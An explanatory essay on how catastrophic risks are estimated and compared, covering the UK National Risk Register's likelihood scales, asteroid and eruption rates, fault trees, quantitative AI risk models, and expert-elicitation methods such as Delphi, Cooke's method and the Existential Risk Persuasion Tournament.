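Suppose a forecaster expects companies to start giving AI agents control of important systems in three years. She puts the chance of a serious accident in each of the next five years at 0%, 0%, 1%, 4% and 4%. Over the whole period, that is 1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.96, or 8.8%. Someone who sees only the 8.8% and converts it to two years, assuming the same risk each year, gets 3.6%. But her figure is 0% for the first two years and 7.8% for the last two. A funder with a two-year budget should therefore ask her for an estimate covering those two years instead of converting the five-year figure.

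The formula also gives the wrong answer when the yearly rate is unknown. It overstates the thirty-year risk for the valley where the yearly chance of flooding is either 4% or zero.

### The UK's National Risk Register

The British government faces all these problems when it draws up its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. The register puts floods, terrorism, power cuts and pandemics on a single chart. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios in the July 2026 edition. Each plotted risk has a score from 1 to 5 for impact and another for likelihood, the government's word for probability.

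Officials estimate the likelihood of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that they still find plausible after setting aside highly unlikely ones. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, this scenario has up to half the population falling ill, and officials put its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. Milder pandemics are presumably more likely, so the chance of a pandemic of any kind is probably higher.

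Such scenarios help people decide how many generators or hospital beds to have ready. Their likelihoods are harder to compare, because each depends on how extreme a version the officials chose. If one department describes a flood it expects once in a hundred years and another describes a cyber attack it expects once in a thousand, the flood will look more likely even if floods and cyber attacks of any given severity are equally common.

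The top score on the impact scale starts too low to separate global catastrophes from much smaller disasters. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, gives more than 1,000 deaths as an indicator of the top score of 5, along with economic costs in the tens of billions of pounds. An industrial accident that killed 1,100 people, a pandemic that killed a million and human extinction would all score 5 for deaths.

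### How officials estimate the likelihoods

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the register, explains in *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) that officials assess accidents and natural hazards differently from malicious acts. For a storm or a dam failure, the responsible department uses data, models and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario happens at least once in five years. For a terrorist or cyber attack, officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into a percentage chance for the next two years. They use a shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly. Experts from industry, charities and universities then challenge the results.

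The same column of the chart can therefore hold a flood estimated largely from records, an equipment failure estimated from a model and an attack estimated largely from judgment. The UK government put hazards and malicious threats on separate charts in chapter 3 of its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2015), and warned that the two scales were "not directly comparable". It has since merged the charts and now says that using one scale allows "like-for-like comparison".

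Expressing both kinds of risk as percentages makes them easier to compare. For malicious risks, however, officials start from a yardstick that links phrases used by intelligence analysts to ranges of probability. The lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers 0% to 5%, which spans three of the register's five likelihood bands. One attack that an analyst calls a remote chance could therefore be 25 times as likely as another, so someone has to make a finer judgment before either can go on the chart.

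### Two years against five

The merged chart has a further problem, which is that it uses the same likelihood bands for both periods. Assuming a constant risk, each band means something different for a malicious act once you convert it to five years:

| Score | Band on the chart | The same band for a malicious risk, converted from two years to five |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 51% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 12–51% |
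| 3 | 1–5% | 2.5–12% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.5% |

On the 2026 chart, conventional attacks on infrastructure share a square with coastal, river and surface water flooding. All have a "significant" impact, the second-highest level, and a likelihood of 1–5%. If the attacks have a 3% chance over two years, they have a 7.3% chance over five, which would put them one likelihood band higher, beside severe space weather and extreme cold. Any malicious risk with a two-year probability between about 2% and 5% would also move up a band.

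The point for infrastructure attacks doesn't describe any particular attack, either. To protect sensitive information, the UK government groups some malicious risks and plots their average score. If three attacks score 2, 3 and 4 for likelihood, the average is 3, which means 1–5%. But the chance that at least one of them happens is 5% or more, because the attack that scores 4 is that likely by itself.

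For a common period, it is better to convert the flood estimates to two years than the attack estimates to five. The formula assumes a constant risk, which is a fair approximation for floods over a few years but not for attacks. Officials chose two years for attacks because the threat changes so fast. A flood with a 7.3% chance over five years has a 3% chance over two, which the planner can compare directly with the attack estimates. If she is deciding on something that will take ten years to build, two-year figures won't help her, and she will need new estimates for the attacks.

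The 2026 edition, for example, has one entry for accidental failure of the water supply and a new one for cyber attacks on water infrastructure. Separating them makes sense for prevention, because replacing old pipes does not stop cyber attacks. But a hospital needs water whatever the cause, so it has to consider both entries, even though they cover different periods.

Comparisons between editions need the same care. The likelihood bands in the 2020 register had the same limits as now but applied to a single year, as the chart in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* shows. The period for natural hazards is now five times as long, and each band starts at five times the probability of the one below, so a hazard with an unchanged yearly risk should have moved up by about one band. If it has kept its old score, officials now think it only about a fifth as likely in any given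 year, even though its likelihood band is the same on both charts.

### What the engineers recommended

*Building resilience* is based on a review that the Cabinet Office commissioned in January 2021 from the Academy, Britain's national academy for engineering. The reviewers consulted more than 130 stakeholders in central and local government and other public bodies, and found that people had more confidence in likelihoods for risks with a long, reliable record than in those for malicious risks. Some stakeholders complained that assessing such different risks was like "comparing apples and oranges".

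The reviewers also found that a single worst-case scenario can hide how likely a risk is overall. Suppose a failure of the phone network could happen in ten independent ways, each with a 0.8% chance over five years. A department that writes up only one of them would put the risk in the second-lowest band. But the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.992^10, or 7.7%, which belongs two bands higher.

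Several of the Royal Academy of Engineering's thirteen recommendations are directly relevant to comparing risks. It asked officials to prepare a range of scenarios for each risk and to review fast-changing risks more often than slow-changing ones. It recommended a separate but linked process for long-term problems, because they rarely take the form of a single event with a worst case. It also said officials should state any protective measures assumed in an impact estimate. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a small danger or strong protection.

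The Academy recommended that likelihood no longer be the main basis for setting priorities, since officials can't estimate it with much confidence for every risk. It proposed testing a chart that plots impact against preparedness instead. The top priorities would be risks that could do great harm and for which the country is badly prepared.

This would help with dangers for which nobody can justify a probability. A hospital can find out whether it could cope with a week without power, even if no one knows how likely that is. But preparedness can't replace probability when money is short. If a country is equally unprepared for two disasters that would do the same damage, and one is a hundred times as likely, it should generally prepare for the more likely one first. The Academy partly accepts this and would keep likelihood as a secondary consideration, useful for natural hazards and for emergency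 capabilities that take a long time to build up.

The government adopted some of the advice. According to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*, the 2023 edition separated out the long-term risks and added variations on the worst-case scenarios. The chart still plots impact against likelihood.

### Where AI goes

The government separates long-term, "chronic" risks from "acute" ones. A risk is acute if it is a distinct event that needs an emergency response, such as a major fire, and chronic if it gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The government treats AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance, so AI has no point of its own on the chart.

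The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, includes AI among its 26 long-term risks. The government considered the usual probabilistic assessment less effective for such lasting and interconnected risks, so it instead gathered evidence on the present state of each risk, used scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. The analysis suggests that organisations do something similar. In one of its examples, criminals use AI to design ransomware, which locks victims out of their files, while a shortage of skilled staff leaves many firms unable to defend themselves. An organisation would imagine how this might unfold over up to twenty years and then decide what to change now.

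AI also enters the register through its effect on other risks. The UK government requires the departments responsible for acute risks to show how chronic risks, including AI, make the acute ones worse. For instance, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people launch them. The scores for cyber attacks should therefore reflect any increase in the danger. The Cabinet Office's announcement of the 2026 edition, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), lists new entries for cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and links them to the rapid advance of AI.

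Under this arrangement, nobody has to invent a probability for "AI", which is not an event and has no harm threshold or date. An AI-assisted attack on a water company can appear once, as a cyber attack, and not again under AI. The arrangement also suits climate change well, because much of the harm climate change could do in Britain over the next five years would come through floods and heatwaves, which already have entries.

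The chronic category suits AI less well, because an AI system could cause a sudden disaster that nobody intended. In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) didn't promise to add them. He pointed to the *Chronic Risks Analysis* and to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include such scenarios. The guide to the July edition still describes AI as a chronic risk.

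Three months after that edition came out, the government announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. Such an incident is an acute risk by the government's own definition. AI's slow effects on jobs or public trust may belong in a chronic list, but an accident that calls for an emergency response within hours should be listed with power failures and cyber attacks.

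Officials could write a worst-case scenario for such an accident and score it like any other. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes a study that applied the UK method to AI in Australia. In it, 64 experts assessed five national-scale threats, including people relying on AI agents that act unreliably. The likelihoods would depend heavily on judgment, as do those for terrorism, which the register has included for years.

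Leaving such accidents off the chart also makes it harder to allocate money among risks. A minister can use the register to roughly compare a pandemic with a national power failure. To compare either with a loss of control over AI, she has to consult another department's list and check that it uses the same harm thresholds, periods and policy assumptions.

A new entry for AI accidents still wouldn't cover the catastrophe that Ord and Hubinger have in mind. Officials who thought that catastrophe highly unlikely would leave it out of their worst-case scenario. If they included it, it would get the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,100 people. To weigh risks of that size, the government would need a second list with a far higher harm threshold and a longer period. Pandemics and nuclear war would have to appear again on that list, in their most extreme forms.

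## Estimates from records and from models, and how firm they are

Asteroid impacts would also belong on that second list. An asteroid wider than 140 metres could devastate a region, but nobody has ever seen one that large hit the Earth. Estimating how often such impacts happen therefore requires combining astronomers' counts of asteroids with a model.

### From a count to a probability

*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculation that six undergraduates did as a term project. They generated five million imaginary asteroids with realistic orbits and used a NASA service to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives a chance of 3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150), or 4 in a billion, per asteroid per year.

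The estimate also requires the number of real asteroids of this size. Astronomers had found 10,502 by mid-2023, which three studies put at 38%, 47% and 55% of the total. Taking 46% gives a total of about 22,800. Multiplying that by each asteroid's annual chance of impact, 4 in a billion, gives a rate of 0.000091 impacts per year, or about one every 11,000 years.

If impacts happen independently at a steady yearly rate *r*, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−rt). For a century, that is 1 − e^(−0.0091), or about 0.9%.

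The estimate rests on only three simulated impacts, so chance affects it a lot. Nugent and colleagues calculate that two or four impacts would have given about 0.6% or 1.2% per century. That range is too narrow, because the standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to about 0.2% to 2.6% per century. A better reason to trust the estimate is that other researchers got similar answers by other methods. Two recent studies imply about 0.4% per century, and one from 1958 implies nearly 0.5%.

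None of the asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of hitting us soon. The risk in the coming century therefore comes from the 54% or so that astronomers haven't found. Counting only those lowers the 0.9% to about 0.5%.

Volcanic eruptions have left a record, but it has large gaps. *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* lists 42 eruptions of more than a trillion tonnes of material in the past 36 million years, or one every 860,000 years. Yet geologists know of four from the past 100,000 years, or one every 25,000. This 34-fold difference is probably because most of the older deposits have eroded or lie buried, rather than because volcanoes have become more active. Even fairly recent eruptions are often missing. *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions* gives only about a 20% chance that the record includes an eruption of 10 billion tonnes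 if it happened before AD 1.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, allowed for the missing eruptions and estimated one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. The chance per century is then about 0.6%, with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. Like any interval, this range covers only the errors that were allowed for in the estimate. Simply dividing 42 eruptions by 36 million years gives 0.012% per century, far below the range.

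### From an impact to the end of humanity

Estimating the risk of human extinction from the rate of impacts or eruptions also requires the chance that such an event would kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, report that volcanologists doubt whether any single eruption could do so. For asteroids, two figures both seem to give the chance of extinction per century, about 1 in 300 million and Ord's 1 in 1,000,000. Uncertainty about whether an impact would kill everyone helps explain why they are so far apart.

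The first comes from Salotti (2022), *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*. He considers only objects about 100 kilometres wide, which would boil off the upper ocean and leave nowhere on the surface to shelter. Extrapolating from craters on the Moon, he estimates about 0.03 such impacts per billion years, which is 3 in a billion per century, or 1 in 330 million.

Most of the gap comes from the different asteroid sizes considered. Asteroids wider than 100 kilometres are about 226 (10^2.354) times rarer than those wider than 10 kilometres, according to the formula that Works in Progress quotes. Dividing the average-century figure of 1 in 1.2 million for 10-kilometre asteroids by 226 gives 1 in 270 million, which is close to Salotti's figure. So the two estimates roughly agree on how often asteroids hit. But Salotti thinks some places would remain safe after a 10-kilometre impact, while Ord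 allows that smaller objects could end humanity's potential, including through a collapse with no recovery.

The 1 in 300 million is also a long-run average, and Salotti doesn't use it as his estimate for this century. No 100-kilometre asteroid is currently near the Earth, and one would generally take millions of years to arrive. He thinks the main danger is from giant comets, which could appear with less than six years' warning. He estimates that 1.5 giant comets have orbits that cross the Earth's, that each passes the Sun once every 165,000 years, and that each has a 2.4 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth per pass. The chance of an impact over a century is then 1.5 × (100/165,000) × 2.4 in a billion, or about 1 in 450 billion. He warns that his results could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

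| Event | Average century | This century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 140 m hits the Earth | 1 in 110 | 1 in 200 |
| Asteroid over 1 km hits the Earth | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Asteroid over 10 km hits the Earth | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 150 million |
| Object of about 100 km hits the Earth | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 450 billion (comets) |
| Existential catastrophe from any asteroid or comet | no figure | 1 in 1,000,000 |

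The 1-kilometre figure for this century is Ord's, as quoted by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, and the averages for 1 and 10 kilometres come from the Works in Progress formula. Someone could truthfully call almost any of these figures "the asteroid risk". Only the last row belongs beside Ord's AI estimate, and that row depends most on judgment.

### What 200,000 years of survival can tell us

We can limit how high the total risk from natural hazards could be, without estimating each one, by considering how long humanity has survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) make Ord's survival argument more precise in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If natural causes had a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping us out each year, humanity would have had about a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would have been less than one in a million. They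 conclude that the true annual risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000.

The risk researcher Seth Baum objects that this ignores how natural hazards interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Solar storms are an example. A storm in 1859 disrupted telegraph networks, and estimates of how often such storms reach Earth range from once in 100 years to once in 500. Our species has therefore lived through between 400 and 2,000 of them. Nearly all were harmless because there were no power grids to damage, so we can't infer from them how a country would cope with months without electricity.

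The same applies to a volcanic winter. Hunter-gatherers survived large eruptions, but they didn't depend on fertiliser factories and container ships. They also had no food stores or vaccines, so we could be safer or less safe than they were.

Baum's objection is strongest against using the record to argue that civilisation won't collapse. The record is better evidence about hazards that would kill people regardless of what they had built, such as a nearby exploding star. For hazards between these extremes, the low rate of extinction among our ancestors is a starting point, but analysts still have to work out what the event would do today.

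### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers face a similar problem with machines that have never failed. A new nuclear power station has no record of meltdowns, but there are failure records for its pumps and valves. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with the first thing to go wrong and works forwards through each safeguard, which may work or fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use both on a large scale.

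Suppose a hospital wants to know how likely it is to lose all power. This happens if both the grid and the backup fail, and the backup fails if either the generator doesn't start or the fuel tank is empty. Say the grid has a 20% chance of failing in a given year, the generator fails to start 4% of the time, and the tank is empty 1% of the time.

- For an "or", multiply the chances that nothing goes wrong and subtract from 1. The backup fails with probability 1 − 0.96 × 0.99, or about 5%.
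- For an "and", multiply the probabilities. The hospital loses all power with probability 0.20 × 0.05, or 1% a year.

An event tree can then trace what follows a complete loss of power. If staff have a 90% chance of moving the most fragile patients in time, the yearly chance of a power loss in which they fail to do so is 1% × 10%, or 0.1%.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one power cut in ten is due to a flood, and that the generator is in the basement. The backup always fails in a flood, which tests on dry days would never reveal. Its chance of failing during a power cut is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%. The hospital's risk is then 2.9% a year, nearly three times the first answer.

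Two people can also use the same tree but put very different probabilities in it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a dispute over laboratory research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes and spreads. Their estimates of the pandemic risk differed by a factor of more than ten million.

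### Models of AI risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025), by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, adapts these methods to AI. The researchers have so far tested their approach mainly on cyber attacks. They choose representative scenarios, break each into steps, estimate the damage without AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. They calculate the expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success.

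In an example with invented numbers, fifty criminal groups each try four times a year to shut down a hospital's computers. They have to break in (a 50% chance), spread through the network (40%) and destroy the backups (10%). An attempt therefore succeeds 2% of the time, so 200 attempts lead to four successful attacks a year on average. At $5 million each, the expected damage is $20 million a year.

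The modellers then ask experts how these numbers would change if the attackers had an AI system that reached a certain score on a hacking test. If the experts think that attempts would double and that the chance of destroying the backups would rise to 20%, the expected damage becomes $80 million. In practice, the experts give a most likely value and a range for each number. A computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible damages.

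The $20 million may rest partly on records of past attacks. The extra $60 million, which is the part about AI, comes from the experts. The model puts their judgment into a more useful form but adds no evidence about AI, so a risk portfolio should list the $60 million as expert-judged.

The rearranging is still worth doing. A security specialist probably knows more about how often criminals manage to destroy backups than about the total damage from AI next year. A critic who thinks the answer is too high can also point to the step she disputes.

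*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists difficulties raised at a workshop of 22 experts. Murray is a co-author, so this is partly a list of problems with his own approach. The first difficulty is data. Tests of AI systems are best at showing whether a system can do something, and much worse at showing how likely anyone is to use it to cause harm. Incident records often leave out whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use AI, it will also become harder to find out how much damage they would have done without it.

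Most current models also treat their steps as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too. Suppose a future system is equally likely to be bad at both of two steps, with a 10% chance of success at each, or good at both, with a 90% chance at each. The average for each step is 50%, so a model that assumes independence gives a 25% chance of succeeding at both. The correct answer is the average of 1% and 81%, which is 41%. Modelling such links takes a lot more judgment, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten form forty-five.

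No set of scenarios covers everything, so the total may be closer to a minimum than a best estimate. This is a serious fault if a regulator wants to know whether a system is safe enough to release, but it matters less to someone choosing between two safeguards against the same attack.

The hardest problem is checking the results, because the catastrophes these models describe have not happened, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with actual floods. Modellers can vary each input and see how much the result changes, which shows where better evidence would help most, but a result that stays stable can still be wrong. Some teams, including SaferAI, have also tried using language models in place of scarce human experts, so that AI systems help judge how dangerous AI systems are.

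Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and checking whether they agree on the size of the risk, or at least on which safeguard helps most. This seems sensible, provided the models' numbers don't all come from the same few people.

### Long chains of uncertain steps

When people multiply several uncertain probabilities, the typical result can be much lower than the average one. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to happen. For each, you think it equally likely that the true probability is 10% or 90%, and the four are independent. There are sixteen equally likely combinations:

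| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.09% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81%, and eleven of the sixteen cases are below 1%. The mean is 0.5^4, or 6.25%, nearly eight times the median. About two thirds of the mean comes from the single case in which all four steps are likely.

The essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022) applied this kind of reasoning to a chain of steps leading to an AI catastrophe and estimated the risk at 1.6%. It argued that we more probably live in a low-risk world than a high-risk one. Critics replied that 1.6% was a middle value, and that someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean.

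The critics are right if the spread represents one person's uncertainty. If you picked at random from sixteen sealed machines, one for each combination in the table, and switched it on, your chance of catastrophe would be 6.25%, even though most of the machines are fairly safe. If the spread instead comes from experts who disagree, how to pool their answers is a separate question. Drawing each step's value from a different expert can also produce a chain of values that none of them believes.

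The essay's point about low-risk and high-risk worlds is still useful to a funder. A study that could identify which of the sixteen machines you had would probably bring good news, and occasionally a very valuable warning.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the calculation is. The chance of an error in the calculation hardly matters for a 10% risk, but it can matter more than anything else for a tiny one. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a way to correct for it in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

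Let X be the disaster. The argument behind the estimate is either sound or flawed, so X can happen in two ways that don't overlap:

P(X) = P(X and sound) + P(X and flawed)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. So

P(X) = P(X|sound)P(sound) + P(X|flawed)P(flawed)

where P(X|sound) means the probability of X if the argument is sound. That is the only part that the scientists have calculated.

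Suppose scientists calculate a risk of 1 in a billion. You think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and that if they have, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The case where they are right adds just under 1 in a billion to your estimate, and the case where they are wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. Your total is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so it would be practically the same if the scientists had calculated 1 in a trillion.

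Particle colliders are a real case. Some people have worried that the collisions could produce something that would destroy the Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates of that risk for one American collider that range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. Applying the same two guesses to the lowest estimate raises it from 1 in 50 million to about 1 in a million.

But the second guess, a 1 in 1,000 risk given a flaw, may be far too high. Cosmic rays have been colliding at much higher energies for billions of years without destroying anything that we can see, which is evidence of safety even if the physicists' theory is wrong. If the risk given a flaw is 1 in a million, the correction adds only 1 in a billion, and the published figure barely changes. A second, independent argument is therefore more useful than a more precise calculation from the first.

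The correction can raise or lower large estimates. Suppose Ord's reasoning about AI has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. His 10% estimate then becomes 8.2% if the risk in that case is 1%, or 18% if it is 50%. AI would stay near the top of his table in both cases. In a portfolio, the correction matters mainly for very small numbers, which are less different than they look. An entry of 1 in 450 billion should not rank below one of 1 in a billion unless the arguments behind both are extraordinarily reliable.

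### Comparing the methods

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without a specific model or data behind it, and that included every source on AI. They then rated the methods informally:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
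| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Adapted large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

The easiest methods tend to be the least rigorous, which helps to explain why so many weak estimates exist. But these ratings apply to methods, and each estimate still has to be judged separately. Extrapolation is rated low for rigour, yet Rougier and colleagues' eruption rate deserves more trust than a fault tree full of guesses, because it comes from a record, with an explicit correction and interval.

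Beard and colleagues also found that extinction researchers keep repeating poor figures when better ones exist. These researchers still often use an old estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although many volcanologists think it is too pessimistic. For AI, where no better figure existed, the review recommended replacing loose surveys with structured methods in which experts must give reasons and reconsider their answers.

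## Collecting expert probabilities and checking them

Suppose a water company wants to estimate the chance that a cyber attack will cut off a city's water for more than a day in the next five years. If it puts six experts in a room, the most senior will probably speak first and the others will move their estimates towards hers. If it surveys them separately and averages the answers, an expert who knows about a weakness in the pumps can't tell the others. Structured methods are designed to let experts share what they know without deferring to one another.

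### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

The oldest of these methods is Delphi, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how it works:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same briefing.
2. Each expert privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the numbers and arguments, without names, including the reasons behind any outlying answers.
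4. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the numbers settle.

Answers in a Delphi panel are anonymous, so the experts can't defer to the most senior person, and they can change their minds without embarrassment. But some will move their estimates towards the middle simply because it is the middle, so agreement at the end is weak evidence that the panel is right. Delphi is also slow, with three rounds typically taking three to four months.

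The IDEA protocol lets the experts talk to each other. Its name comes from its four steps, which Anca Hanea and colleagues set out in 2017:

1. Investigate: each expert looks into the question and privately gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and then a best guess.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the experts argue about the evidence and about what the question means.
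3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. Aggregate: the facilitator combines the numbers, usually by averaging the best guesses.

Asking for the extremes first guards against overconfidence, because the expert has to think of reasons why the probability could be much higher or lower before she settles on an estimate. The discussion catches misunderstandings, such as when one specialist has been counting attacks that only contaminate the water. Since the experts don't have to agree, they are under less pressure to give in.

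Roger Cooke's method, from his book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), tests the experts before relying on them. Each expert answers the questions that matter and perhaps twenty others whose answers the facilitator knows, such as how many water companies reported a break-in last year. For each one she gives a low, a middle and a high figure. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

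If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 18 of the 20 true answers will fall within her 90% ranges. If seven fall outside, her ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about one time in 400. Cooke's method would then give her little or no weight in the combined estimate. It also gives more weight to experts with narrower ranges, so nobody can score well by giving very wide ones.

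Scoring experts on test questions protects the planner from trusting people because they are famous or sound sure of themselves. It works only if the test questions call on the same knowledge as the real ones. Researchers used this method in 2019 to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level, and a specialist's accuracy on recent ice loss is probably some guide to her accuracy on future loss. Nobody has found test questions that are as good a guide to the accuracy of estimates of human extinction.

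### How the question changes the answer

None of these protocols corrects for a badly framed question, and framing matters most when the probability is tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates while running a tournament on existential risk in 2022. According to a discussion beneath its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in X") instead of a percentage. A drop of that size would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

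One explanation is that a percentage makes people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. But the odds question seems to have come with examples of very unlikely events, which alone could have lowered the answers. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, but a weaker effect could still be large. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only a thousand, it would cut a 3% risk to 0.003%.

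People tend to give a category a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students what share of deaths have various causes. Students who judged natural causes as a whole said 58%, while the answers of those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other causes separately. Naming a cause makes people think of cases they would otherwise have overlooked, or leads them to give it too much weight. A planner who lists pandemics in three lines and AI in one will therefore tend to make pandemics look worse. It is safer to split every risk about equally finely, or to ask for the total as well as the parts and have the experts reconcile them.

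Rounding matters little for an estimate of 47%, but a lot for one of 0.01%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the median graduate put the chance that nuclear weapons cause human extinction at 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Many people probably thought the risk was small and wrote down the smallest whole number above zero, because the figures taken literally would put all the risk before 2050 in the first eight years. Superforecasters, who were used to decimals, gave 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.074%.

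Rounding makes even ordinary forecasts less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) found this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* when they rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the coarse steps that everyday probability phrases imply.

No one has a proven solution to these problems. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

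### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger's warning applies to his own institute's tournament, which produced the widely quoted medians of 3% and 0.38% for human extinction through AI. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The superforecasters' track records came mostly from questions that resolved within two years.

The institute recruited the experts through advertisements and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. They were not a cross-section of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long regarded AI as one of the gravest dangers. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that eight of the 14 experts on biological risk were graduate students.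 Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. They discussed the forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters.
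3. They joined mixed teams, which wrote up the best arguments for high and low estimates.
4. They read another team's arguments and gave their final numbers.

The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. For dates after 2030, which are too far off to score, it also rewarded people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The participants who best predicted those answers gave lower risks. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the top fifth of superforecasters put AI extinction at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Preferring those figures would be rash, since the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

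A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. These were the median estimates for 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
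| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups thought natural events other than disease, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, were the least likely to cause a catastrophe. The superforecasters put the chance at 0.05% and the experts at 0.09%. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from these events at 0.0043%.

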